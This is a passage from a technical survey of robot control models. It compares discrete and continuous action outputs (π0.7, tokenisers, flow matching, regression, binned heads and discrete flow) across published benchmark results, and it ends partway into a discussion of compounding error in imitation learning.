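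π0.7 takes both discrete and continuous inputs. Its predecessor, π0.6, received the robot's joint readings as quantised values written as text. π0.7 instead uses a linear layer to turn each reading of the whole body into one real-valued vector. But its text prompt still includes the episode length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. For example, a prompt might specify "Speed: 8000" for the length, a quality score of 5 and no mistakes.

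π0.7 learned from good demonstrations, but also from clumsy ones, failed attempts and the recorded runs of earlier models. Flow matching trains the policy to reproduce this whole distribution, so on its own it does not stop the policy from sometimes reproducing the clumsy behaviour. These labels address that problem. During training, they describe how well each episode went, and at run time the operator asks for the highest quality and a fast pace. Decision Transformer's return-to-go works in much the same way.

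A test on laundry folding supports this use of labels. Ai and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but adding data without labels could make the model worse.

Without extra training for each task, π0.7 matched the company's specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, including models improved with reinforcement learning. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, most of them small and light. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms.

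Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues caution that with so much data it is hard to be sure a task is new. Their main ablations vary the prompt and the training data but not the action design, so the results show that the design works at this scale but don't measure how much it contributes.

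In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users, who can train them further on their own data and run them over the internet. The latest π model on the company's list of releases is π0.7.

### Tokens for training in other laboratories

Other companies have adopted the same division of labour. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company X Square Robot, describes a tokeniser used only to train the backbone. The tokeniser encodes the demonstrations in advance, the backbone learns to predict the codes, and a flow-matching expert learns the continuous actions. The robot then runs without the tokeniser or the part of the network that predicts codes.

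Tokens that are never decoded do not have to reproduce the movement exactly. Kang and colleagues instead wanted codes that relate to what the robot sees and is told to do. Their tokeniser uses residual quantisation with four codebooks. They trained the first codebook so that a small transformer could predict hidden codes from their neighbours, which favours a limited set of common motions. They also trained the encoder to produce vectors closer to those that a vision-language model produces for the same scene.

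The resulting codes reconstruct movements less accurately than FAST, with an average error of 0.0169 against 0.0145, and much less accurately than 256 plain bins, at 0.0049. Yet a model trained with these codes performed better than the same model trained with FAST, completing an average of 77.4% of the steps against 73.0% over seven real tasks with ten trials each. With a version of the tokeniser trained only for reconstruction, the average was 69.1%. These margins are modest for so few trials, but the ranking supports the conclusion that Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues reached about reconstruction.

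*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a model trained first on tokens and then on continuous actions. For 500,000 steps, the backbone learned to predict FAST tokens and answer questions about images. The developers then discarded the tokens, because they introduce error, and attached a new flow-matching network. Unlike Driess and colleagues, they let the backbone keep learning in this second stage, though at a lower rate than the new network. The model succeeded in 93.6% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 79.8% for π0.5. Blocking gradients is evidently not required for good results, but it is unclear from these scores whether it would have helped, because the two models also differ in data and size.

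Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* that the backbone and the expert should interact more. In π0 and its successors, the backbone processes the scene once and plays no further part while the expert refines the action. In the paper's system, JADE, the backbone also processes the current noisy action at every integration step and sends updated guidance to the expert. Gradients from flow matching reach the backbone too. The new connections start at zero strength to avoid disturbing the backbone early in training, and grow only as they prove useful.

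JADE gives the backbone its own training objective for actions without using discrete tokens. It uses the encoder from OAT, the coarse-to-fine tokeniser, but leaves out the rounding, so eight short real-valued vectors summarise each chunk. The backbone learns to recover these vectors from noisy versions of them. Built on π0.5, JADE raised the average success rate on four real-world two-armed tasks by 20.8 percentage points. On RoboTwin scenes with unfamiliar clutter and lighting, it raised success by 8.4 points, to 54.4%.

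So a backbone can also learn about actions from continuous targets. But because JADE starts from π0.5, whose backbone had already learned from FAST tokens, it does not show that a model could skip the discrete stage.

### HiFlow: autoregression without a tokeniser

One attraction of tokenisers such as OAT is that they let a model generate a movement from coarse to fine. *HiFlow* (Yashima, Seno and colleagues, 2026) also works from coarse to fine, but without discrete tokens. It describes an action chunk at several levels of detail by averaging over time. If a joint moves through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the coarsest description is the overall mean, 0.4. The next is the means of the two halves, 0.2 and 0.6, and the last is the original sequence.

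The transformer works through these levels of detail autoregressively, from coarse to fine. At each level, it takes the coarser values it has already generated as input and produces a vector for every position. A small flow-matching network then turns these vectors into real-valued actions rather than tokens from a vocabulary.

An earlier method, CARP, used the same coarse-to-fine order with a learned codebook and cross-entropy. It needed a separate stage to train the tokeniser, and its codes introduced rounding errors. HiFlow trains everything together, and Yashima and colleagues report better results than CARP and two diffusion policies, in simulation and on a real robot. Its drawback is the computation it needs. A chunk of eight steps has four levels, and each level takes one pass through the transformer and 25 through the smaller flow-matching network, or 104 passes in all.

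### World action models

π0.7 can also take pictures of a desired future as input. A separate image generator, called a world model, draws what the cameras should see in a few seconds, and π0.7 works out the actions that lead there. These pictures were critical when the robot had to carry food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what its demonstrations showed. The world model outputs only images, and π0.7 outputs only actions.

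World action models predict future video and the matching actions together, so that what they learn from video can shape the movement. Only the actions go to the motors. On RoboDojo, a demanding benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, *Meituan-Robotics-0* lists success rates between 24% and 32% for four world action models and between 9% and 35% for ten vision-language-action models. The best score belongs to a vision-language-action model, but most of the other vision-language-action models score below all four world action models. The models' training data varied widely, so the comparison does not isolate the value of predicting video.

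### LeCun's argument about continuous data

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Ishan Misra raised an objection to predicting video in *Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence* (2021). A language model can express uncertainty about the next word with a softmax over its vocabulary, but nobody can list all possible video frames. They wrote that researchers did not know how to represent suitable probability distributions over such high-dimensional continuous spaces.

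The difficulty lies in making the probabilities add up to one. If a network gives each possible output $x$ a score $s(x)$, the probability density is

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{s(x)}}{\int e^{s(x')}\,dx'} .$$

For a vocabulary, the integral becomes a sum over perhaps 128,000 entries, which is easy to compute. A π0 chunk has up to $50\times18=900$ real numbers, so even a crude grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{900}$ cells.

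Flow matching avoids the integral because the network never scores all the alternatives. Its loss compares a predicted velocity with a known one, and generating an action takes only a few steps along the predicted velocity. However, the probability of a particular action becomes harder to compute. Ai and colleagues note that their expert optimises an approximate bound on the log-probability, where a softmax would give the exact value. This matters little for copying demonstrations, but it complicates policy-gradient methods, which rely on that probability.

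The π models largely overcome the objection for robot actions, since they sample useful movements from a continuous distribution with hundreds of dimensions. π0.7's image generator, also trained by flow matching, does the same for camera views. But LeCun also argued, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), that a model should predict an abstract description of the future and leave out details that are unpredictable or irrelevant, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. An action chunk contains few such details, because nearly every number in it moves a joint. Success with actions therefore does not show that predicting every pixel is a good way to plan.

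## Controlled comparisons of discrete and continuous action outputs

The π models differ from earlier systems in data, backbone and training as well as in how they produce actions, so their results cannot show how much the action output contributes. Other researchers have tried to isolate its effect by changing the output while keeping the network and data the same or nearly the same. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group found that real numbers beat bins, another that bins can match or beat real numbers, and a third that plain regression does as well as flow matching on most tasks.

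### Chunks and continuous values in OpenVLA-OFT

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for a better way to adapt OpenVLA to new tasks. They fine-tuned it on four LIBERO suites, with 500 demonstrations each. OpenVLA normally outputs actions one binned token at a time, and they changed this in stages.

The first stage kept the bins but introduced *parallel decoding*. The transformer receives a row of empty placeholders, one for each number it has to produce, and every position can attend to every other. It then outputs all the numbers in a single pass, which means 56 numbers for a chunk of eight actions.

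In the second stage, a small feed-forward network replaced the layer that scores vocabulary entries. It output real numbers and was trained to minimise the absolute error. Another version generated real numbers by diffusion.

| Output | Average success (%) | Long tasks (%) | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, one symbol at a time, no chunks | 76.5 | 53.7 | 4.2 |
| Bins, parallel decoding, chunks of eight | 90.2 | 86.5 | 108.8 |
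| Regression, parallel decoding, chunks of eight | 95.3 | 90.7 | 109.7 |
| Diffusion with 50 steps, parallel decoding, chunks of eight | 95.4 | 91.1 | 4.2 |

The regression version scored 18.8 points higher than the original model. Chunks and parallel decoding contributed 13.7 of those points, and continuous values contributed 5.1. Chunks and parallel decoding also produced nearly all of the 26-fold gain in speed. Kim and colleagues report 97.1% for their complete system, OpenVLA-OFT, which scores higher still because it also receives a wrist camera's images and the robot's joint readings.

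Each version went through 2,000 trials, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain a five-point gap. But the continuous version also had a deeper output network than the version with bins, which may account for part of its lead.

The success of binned chunks is surprising, because in the VQ-VLA experiments OpenVLA got worse when it generated chunks of five actions with the same bins. Decoding probably explains the difference, since a model that produces all the symbols at once does not receive the previous one as input and so cannot learn to copy it.

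Regression performed as well as diffusion and was much faster. Cutting diffusion from 50 steps to five raised its speed to 35 actions a second and lowered success on the long tasks only slightly, to 90.0%, but diffusion with a single step failed every trial.

Kim and colleagues also tested regression on a real two-armed robot, with an extra mechanism to make the model use the instruction. On average, this model completed more of the four tasks than a fine-tuned π0 or a Diffusion Policy trained from scratch. They left out the original OpenVLA because it was too slow for this robot, and they did not test parallel bins there either, so the real-world results do not show how quantisation affects performance.

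OpenVLA's earlier training on robot data represented actions as bins, but it still helped the regression version, whose average on LIBERO fell by 5.2 points without it. A model can evidently learn about robot control from discrete symbols and then use that knowledge to output real numbers, as the π models do.

### Regression against flow on 28 benchmarks

If regression does as well as diffusion, the left-or-right problem cannot matter much on these tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters on 28 other common benchmarks by comparing regression with flow matching. The inputs ranged from object positions to camera images and 3D point clouds.

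For most benchmarks they used two transformers and one convolutional network, all designed for diffusion policies and each with about 20 million parameters. For LIBERO they fine-tuned π0. They turned each flow network into a regression network by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero and training it to output the action directly. Their study tests the main argument for discrete outputs, that a policy has to represent several different good actions, although it includes no discrete outputs itself.

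Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need great precision. One of these is Tool-Hang, in which a simulated arm fits a hook into a stand and hangs a tool on it. The average success rates over three training runs and five checkpoints, in percent, were:

| Network | Regression | Flow matching | Two-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from Diffusion Policy | 37 | 75 | 85 |
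| Second diffusion transformer | 25 | 61 | 72 |
| Convolutional network | 59 | 73 | 71 |

Pan and colleagues devised the two-step policy, which is described below. With regression, changing the network changes the score by 34 points, while flow matching adds only 14 points with the convolutional network. In earlier comparisons that paired diffusion with a modern network and regression with an old one, diffusion's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the network.

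### Evidence against the multimodality explanation

The usual explanation for the success of flow and diffusion policies is *multimodality*, meaning that the same observation has several separate good actions. Pan and colleagues looked for it where it should be easiest to find. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, so that going left was as good as going right, and drew many actions from the trained flow policy. The actions formed a single cluster, and every path went to the same side. Pan and colleagues also found no separate clusters in a simulated kitchen with several possible first jobs, or just before the insertion in Tool-Hang.

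Next, the robot executed the average of 64 sampled actions. If half of the samples had gone left and half right, the average would have sent it into the middle. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

Finally, they removed the variation from the demonstrations. They recorded new Tool-Hang data from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so that each situation had exactly one action. Flow matching still did better, with 72% against 64% for regression. On the original human demonstrations, the corresponding averages were 78% and 58%. (These averages come from a different summary than the table above, so the two sets of numbers should not be mixed.)

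This last test is less decisive than the others. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human data may account for more than half of the original 20. But the gap may also have shrunk because a neural network's movements are easier for regression to imitate. Multimodality cannot be the whole explanation, because an 8-point gap remains.

Pan and colleagues think demonstrators rarely do different things in almost exactly the same situation, because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few. A policy that learns only one action for each position can then still go left from one and right from another nearby. In the simulated kitchen, where demonstrators did the jobs in different orders, the regression policy produced about as many different orders as the flow policy.

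They also considered whether repeated computation lets a flow policy change its action more sharply as the observation changes. They proved a limit on this effect for a case with only one peak. Suppose that, for each observation, the actions follow a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve, and that $\kappa$ measures how concentrated it is. If the velocity field changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the observation, the finished policy satisfies

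$$\lVert\nabla_o \pi(z,o)\rVert\le L\sqrt{1+1/\kappa},$$

where $z$ is the starting noise. Even infinitely many integration steps therefore add no more than a constant factor. In practice the regression policies were the more sensitive ones. On Tool-Hang with object positions as input, their measured sensitivity was 1.71, compared with 1.41 for flow.

### A two-step policy that matches flow

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built the *minimal iterative policy*, which uses regression twice. The network receives the observation $o$, a rough action and a number that marks the step. Its training loss is

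$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\rVert^2\right],$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action and $z$ is random noise. The first term trains an ordinary prediction. The second trains the network to recover the correct action from a slightly shrunken and noisy copy. At run time there is no noise:

$$\hat a_0=\pi_\theta(o,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9\,\hat a_0,\,0.9).$$

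Suppose the correct position is 0.50 and the first prediction is 0.46. The second step receives $0.9\times0.46=0.414$. During training on this example, the second step's inputs were mostly between 0.35 and 0.55, so the network was trained to move values like 0.414 towards 0.50.

This policy gives one action per observation, so it cannot represent both ways round an obstacle, yet it performed as well as flow matching. On LIBERO it averaged 92.7%, compared with 92.5% for flow matching, 90.6% for regression with squared error and 85.4% for regression with absolute error. It needs two passes through the network, whereas the flow policies in most of these tests used nine.

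Noise in training and the second step are both necessary. In Tool-Hang tests, averaged over the three networks, the two-step policy trained with noise succeeded in 80% of trials. Removing either the noise or the second step lowered success to 54%. Keeping both steps but training only the final output lowered it to 42%.

The methods had similar errors on held-out recordings, so more accurate copying of demonstrations does not explain the two-step policy's better performance. Pan and colleagues also pushed the robot slightly off course in simulation. In these unfamiliar states, flow matching and the two-step policy produced actions closer to combinations of the experts' actions in nearby states. The researchers call this *manifold adherence* and say they do not know what causes it.

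### Vision encoders and the size of the codebook

A policy's vision encoder turns camera images into vectors, and a better encoder should give the policy more useful information. In *The Compression Gap*, Shiba (2026) tested whether this benefit depends on the type of action output. The experiment compared a diffusion policy with one that used OAT, the tokeniser that represents a movement as eight symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. Both policies used the same type of transformer and learned the ten long tasks in LIBERO.

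Shiba first crossed the two outputs with two encoders and two transformer sizes, making eight combinations. The weaker encoder was ResNet-18, a small image network whose output here has 64 numbers. The stronger one was SigLIP, which learned from images and text on the web and outputs 1,152 numbers. Two further encoders, tested only with the smaller transformer, extended the comparison. The success rates in percent were:

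| Encoder | Transformer | Diffusion | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | small | 36.4 | 53.8 |
| SigLIP | small | 57.6 | 57.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | small | 62.8 | 44.2 |
| DINOv2 | small | 63.8 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-18 | large | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| SigLIP | large | 70.0 | 58.4 |

Replacing ResNet-18 with SigLIP improved the diffusion policy by 21.2 points with the small transformer and 26.0 with the large one. The same change improved OAT by 3.6 and 10.4 points. Which output is better depends on the encoder. OAT leads by 17 points with ResNet-18 and a small transformer, but diffusion leads by 13 with DINOv2.

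Shiba explains the difference by the limited capacity of the codebook. Let $O$ be the observation, $Z$ the encoder's output, $T$ the sequence of symbols and $A$ the action. Each depends on the observation only through the one before it, and no such step can add information about the observation. The mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, therefore satisfies

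$$I(O;A)\le I(Z;T)\le 8\log_2 1000\approx 80\text{ bits}.$$

If the discrete tokens already carry as much information as they can, a better encoder cannot pass any more to the action, whereas a diffusion policy has no such fixed limit.

The inequality is correct, but it does not show that the policy comes close to the limit. Eighty bits can distinguish about $10^{24}$ movements. A full codebook would explain why OAT stops improving with better encoders, but not why it loses almost ten points when SigLIP 2 replaces ResNet-18.

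Shiba tested the explanation by enlarging the codebook, which should let OAT benefit more from using SigLIP instead of ResNet-18. The gain was 3.6 points with 1,000 symbols, 15.2 with 1,920 and 4.0 with 4,375. The larger gain at 1,920 came mainly from a fall in the ResNet-18 score, from 53.8% to 42.6%. The SigLIP score, which the larger codebook should have raised, rose only from 57.4% to 57.8%.

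Part of this pattern may be due to chance, because Shiba used the best success rate reached during training and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The OAT paper reported 46.9% for a codebook of 4,375 symbols, compared with Shiba's 54.6% with ResNet-18. The experiment gives good evidence that the diffusion policy gained more from better encoders, but little evidence that the codebook's size was the reason.

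The capacity argument also applies much less to plain bins, because a chunk of 32 actions with seven numbers each and 256 bins (8 bits) per number can carry $32\times7\times8=1{,}792$ bits. This is over 20 times as much as OAT's eight symbols can carry.

### Four action heads on one backbone

In October 2026, a group at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon that included several of Pan's co-authors added discrete outputs to the comparison. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, combined two choices: real numbers or bins, and one pass or several. This gives four action heads:

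- *Continuous regression* outputs the whole chunk as real numbers in one pass and trains on squared error.
- *Continuous flow* uses flow matching, as in π0.
- *One-pass bins*, which the paper calls discrete regression, uses a softmax over bins for every number at once, trains with cross-entropy and takes the most likely bin for each number.
- *Discrete flow* starts from random bins and revises them over several steps.

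All four heads used the PaliGemma backbone with π0's weights and an action network of about 370 million parameters. They were trained on the same mix of simulated kitchen tasks, LIBERO scenes and real DROID recordings. Each action chunk has 24 steps of seven numbers, or 168 numbers in all, and each number's range is divided into 512 equal bins.

Discrete flow works much like continuous flow, except that every intermediate state consists of bins. Each training step picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and corrupts the demonstrated chunk, keeping each bin with probability $\alpha(t)=t^3$ and otherwise replacing it with a random one. The network takes the corrupted chunk, the time and the observation as input, and learns by cross-entropy to predict the original bin at every position.

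To generate an action, the program begins with random bins in all 168 positions. At each step the network proposes a new symbol for every position, and the program accepts each proposal with probability

$$\eta_n=\frac{\alpha(t_{n+1})-\alpha(t_n)}{1-\alpha(t_n)}.$$

With five equal steps, these probabilities are about 1%, 6%, 16%, 38% and 100%. The chunk changes slowly at first, and the last step resamples every symbol based on the others. Unlike autoregression, discrete flow can revise any symbol it has already chosen.

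Other robot models use this method. According to Yi and colleagues' review, DFM-VLA, a vision-language-action model from earlier in 2026, uses a variant that corrupts symbols to nearby bins more often than to distant ones.

### Factorisation error

One-pass bins have a weakness that a single number does not reveal. The head chooses the bin for each number separately, as if

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_{168}\mid o)=\prod_{j=1}^{168}p(z_j\mid o).$$

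Suppose that demonstrators pick up a mug in three ways, which differ in the hand's sideways position and the angle of the wrist:

| Share of demonstrations | Position | Wrist angle |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | left | 0° |
| 30% | centre | 90° |
| 30% | right | 90° |

The most common position is left (40%), and the most common angle is 90° (60%). A head that takes the most likely bin for each number therefore puts the hand on the left and turns the wrist to 90°, a combination that nobody demonstrated, even though the probabilities for each number are exactly right. Yi and colleagues call this *factorisation error*. Sampling each number at random would still produce combinations that nobody demonstrated 48% of the time.

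In one simulated fridge-closing task, the arm could either keep moving or move and then hold still. An action head that selects the action for each timestep separately may switch between these two plans partway through a chunk.

Discrete flow can avoid these errors because each proposal depends on the current chunk. Late in the process, if the position is already "right", the network gives nearly all of the probability to 90°. Autoregression is another remedy. When Yi and colleagues generated the 24 steps in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, success on their main benchmark rose from 27.1% to 42.8%. This is good evidence that consistency over time matters, although autoregression takes 24 passes through the action network instead of one.

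### Classifier-free guidance

Yi and colleagues also improved the bins with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation that strengthens the influence of the input. In training, the program hides the observation from the action head in 10% of examples. The head therefore also learns $p(k\mid\varnothing)$, how common bin $k$ is when it knows nothing about the scene. At run time, the program combines this with the normal prediction:

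$$p_{\text{guided}}(k\mid o)\propto p(k\mid o)\left(\frac{p(k\mid o)}{p(k\mid\varnothing)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The guidance weight $\lambda$ was usually 2, and zero means no guidance. The rule favours bins that the observation makes more likely than usual.

For example, suppose that the head gives "hold still" a probability of 0.5 and "move left" 0.4, with the rest on other bins. Holding still is common in the data, so without the observation the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. With $\lambda=2$, the scores become

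$$\frac{0.5^3}{0.4^2}\approx0.78\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.4^3}{0.1^2}=6.4.$$

Moving left is now clearly favoured. The backbone processes the scene only once, so the extra computation is a second pass through the action head. Continuous flow can apply the same idea to its velocities. Regression has no distribution to adjust, so Yi and colleagues did not apply guidance to it.

They describe guidance as sharpening the distribution, which makes conflicting choices less likely. Sharpening alone cannot help one-pass bins, because the head always takes the most likely bin, and raising all the probabilities to the same power doesn't change which bin that is. Guidance changes the robot's actions only through the division by $p(k\mid\varnothing)$, as in the example. Some of its benefit may therefore come from overriding common default movements rather than from making the numbers consistent.

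### Results on RoboCasa and real robots

The main test was RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks in kitchens. Each evaluation had 500 episodes, some with combinations of skills that were new to the policy. Yi and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a backbone from π0.5. The success rates below are in percent, with the standard deviation over five evaluation seeds:

| Action head | π0 backbone | π0.5 backbone |
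|---|---|---|
| Discrete flow | 53.9 ± 1.2 | 60.2 ± 1.9 |
| Continuous flow | 52.7 ± 3.4 | 58.2 ± 2.4 |
| One-pass bins with guidance | 49.2 ± 1.4 | 55.8 ± 3.1 |
| Continuous regression | 38.8 ± 3.3 | 42.4 ± 1.2 |
| One-pass bins without guidance | 27.1 ± 1.2 | – |

On RoboCasa, one-pass uniform bins score almost 12 points below regression without guidance and about 10 points above it with guidance, so the paper's statement that one-pass bins consistently beat regression needs qualifying.

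The lead of discrete flow over continuous flow is too small to mean much. The standard error of the 1.2-point difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2+3.4^2}{5}}\approx1.6$$

points, so the difference is smaller than its own uncertainty. This calculation covers only the luck of the evaluation. The researchers trained each head once and reported the best of its last five checkpoints, and another training run could easily change the order.

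With a frozen backbone, every head did badly, with continuous flow scoring 13.4% and discrete flow 11.2%. In the main tests, the policies predicted positions relative to where the hand was when the chunk began. When they had to predict absolute positions instead, discrete flow fell to 47.0%, continuous flow fell to 39.0%, and regression fell even further, to 17.4%. This was discrete flow's only clear win over continuous flow on this benchmark.

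Yi and colleagues also trained the policies on a real robot to throw bottles into bins, open pen caps and turn a mug upright. They report that discrete outputs again matched or outperformed continuous ones. They found the same for policies trained from scratch on single simulated tasks, including Tool-Hang, but that comparison was weaker because the discrete and continuous networks had different layouts and each evaluation had only 32 episodes.

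### What bins do well, and what remains unexplained

Rounding did not limit the discrete heads. On all six sets of held-out recordings, discrete flow predicted the hand's position more accurately than continuous flow, and one-pass bins beat regression on three. However, position error did not predict success on the tasks.

Yi and colleagues suggest that bins preserve quick changes that squared error smooths out. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Depending on the dataset, the median chunk had 4% to 29% of the demonstrations' jerk with regression and 29% to 131% with one-pass bins.

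A small experiment with artificial curves supports this idea. When the fine detail of a curve was a smooth wave, regression's error was about 250 times lower than that of one-pass bins. When the detail was a square wave, which jumps between two values, the bins' squared error was 3.2 times lower than regression's. The most likely bin can switch suddenly even if the bins' scores change gradually, so bins suit sudden changes such as closing a gripper.

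The evidence that factorisation error limited the performance of one-pass bins is weaker than the paper suggests. Yi and colleagues counted the positions in a chunk where the head divided its probability between two well-separated groups of bins. One-pass bins had 3.0 such positions on average, and discrete flow with ten steps had 0.6. But with only two steps, discrete flow had 4.9 and still succeeded in 47.0% of trials, compared with 27.1% for one-pass bins. Increasing the steps from five to 20 cut the count from 1.5 to 0.2 without a consistent gain in success.

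### Tokeniser tests

Discrete flow did no better with more elaborate tokenisers than with uniform bins. Its success rate was 53.9% with uniform bins, 52.4% with finite scalar quantisation, 46.2% with FAST and 38.2% with residual quantisation. Each result uses the best settings found for that tokeniser, including how often the robot replanned, so small differences mean little.

How well a tokeniser works can depend on how the model generates its symbols. FAST worked best when the model generated them in sequence, with a success rate of 48.2%. During training, nearly all sequences generated this way decoded to a valid movement, compared with 25–40% for discrete flow and none for the one-pass head.

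With quantile bins, which each hold an equal share of the training data, the one-pass head reached 49.8% without guidance, and adding guidance made almost no difference. Yi and colleagues have no firm explanation, but the guidance formula points to a possible one. Without scene input, the head gives all quantile bins about the same probability, so dividing by $p(k\mid\varnothing)$ changes little. Common movements are also spread over many narrow bins and no longer dominate the choice. Quantile bins may therefore already provide the correction that guidance makes to uniform bins.

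Telling the model which bins are adjacent helped little. Discrete flow with the type of corruption that DFM-VLA uses reached 52.8%, and a second version of it reached only 4.6%. The networks seem to learn the order of the bins anyway. In policies trained on real data from two-armed robots, a bin's output vector was most similar to that of an adjacent bin in 88% of cases for one-pass bins and in every case for discrete flow.

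### Reconciling the studies

Uniform bins predicted in one pass without guidance did worse than regression in both studies, by about 5 points in OpenVLA-OFT and about 12 on RoboCasa. The gap may be larger on RoboCasa because the chunks there are longer, and a head that makes 168 separate choices has more chances to combine incompatible ones than a head that makes 56.

Earlier comparisons often made bins look worse than this because the models using bins also generated the symbols one at a time. Discrete Diffusion VLA, cited by Yi and colleagues, reported 81.2% on LIBERO for bins generated one at a time, 94.2% for bins generated in parallel and 94.9% for continuous diffusion.

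Regression has less consistent results. It roughly matches diffusion or flow matching on LIBERO but trails continuous flow by 14 points on RoboCasa. The training data could explain this. Kim and colleagues trained on a few hundred similar demonstrations at a time, whereas Yi and colleagues used about 176 million frames from many tasks and sources. In a large, varied dataset, similar situations are more likely to be paired with conflicting actions, which regression averages. Pan and colleagues found little multimodality in single tasks and left open how much there is when one policy learns many tasks.

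A better backbone helped Yi and colleagues' binned policies at least as much as their continuous ones, although *The Compression Gap* seems to predict that discrete policies will gain little from better vision. Switching from π0's weights to π0.5's added 6.3 points for discrete flow, 6.6 for guided one-pass bins, 5.5 for continuous flow and 3.6 for regression. The bins can carry about 1,500 bits per chunk, so the results are consistent with Shiba's explanation. But they show that quantising actions does not always prevent a policy from benefiting from improvements elsewhere in the model.

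Differences in training can also outweigh the choice of output. Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on each LIBERO suite separately for up to 150,000 steps, and regression with absolute error scored 90.7% on the long tasks. Pan and colleagues trained π0 on all 130 LIBERO tasks together for 50,000 steps, and regression with absolute error scored 62.4% on the same long tasks. Squared error scored 78.0% in Pan and colleagues' set-up, 15.6 points higher than absolute error. Yi and colleagues used only squared error for regression on RoboCasa, so absolute error might have changed its score there as well.

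## How small action errors grow in continuous control

In several of the comparisons above, a policy's error on held-out recordings did not predict how often it succeeded. One reason is that recordings contain only situations the demonstrator reached. When a policy trained on these recordings controls the robot, each small error moves the robot slightly away from those situations, which tends to lead to further errors. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

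A single number is enough to show the effect. Let $d_t$ be the robot's deviation from the demonstrated path. Suppose every step multiplies the existing deviation by $a$ and adds a new error of 0.01:

$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+0.01,\qquad d_0=0.$$

If $a=0.9$, old errors fade and the deviation stays below 0.1 however long the task lasts. After 50 steps, the deviation reaches 0.5 if $a=1$ and about 11.6 if $a=1.1$. The policy's own error is 0.01 per step in all three cases, so a test on recordings would give the same result for each. More accurate copying helps little when $a=1.1$, because halving the error to 0.005 only delays the same deviation by about seven steps.

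The factor $a$ depends on the policy as well as the robot. For example, the system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$ shrinks deviations when $u_t=0$. A policy that overcorrects with $u_t=-2x_t$ changes it to $x_{t+1}=-1.1x_t$, and deviations then grow in size at every step.

A standard remedy is DAgger (data aggregation). The learned policy runs, an expert supplies the correct actions for the states it reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*). This requires an expert who stays available. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies what a learner can achieve from a fixed set of demonstrations.

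### Why continuous actions are harder to copy

For discrete actions, older theory shows that the total loss grows only polynomially with the horizon $H$. A policy that picks exactly the expert's action at each step stays on the expert's path. If it makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each step, the chance that it has left the path within $H$ steps is at most $Hp$. If the loss is at most 1 per step, the total loss is at most $H^2p$.

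With real-valued actions, a policy almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with slope at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function on average, but in the worst case the probability of an exact match at a new point is zero. Quantisation makes exact matches possible, but it introduces rounding error, which they note can also compound exponentially.

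### The lower bound for simple imitators

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that compounding can be exponential even in systems that seem easy to control. Their systems satisfy a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any change in the state $x$ or action $u$ fades exponentially:

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,$$

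with $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. This holds for the system on its own (*open loop*) and for the system under the expert's control (*closed loop*). The expert is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, and the demonstrations contain no noise. The learner does not know the system's dynamics.

The theorem covers *simple* imitators, which are policies that use only the current state, have an average action that varies smoothly with that state, and have the same distribution of randomness, if any, in every state. Examples are a regression network that takes one state as input and a Gaussian policy of fixed width.

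For these problems, a learner with $n$ demonstrations can reach an error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's own states, and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. But for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one system in the family has an expected execution error of at least

$$C_2\min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's average action changes and how sharply it bends. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The bound also covers offline reinforcement learning, because it depends on the policy that comes out and not on how the algorithm found it.

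### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

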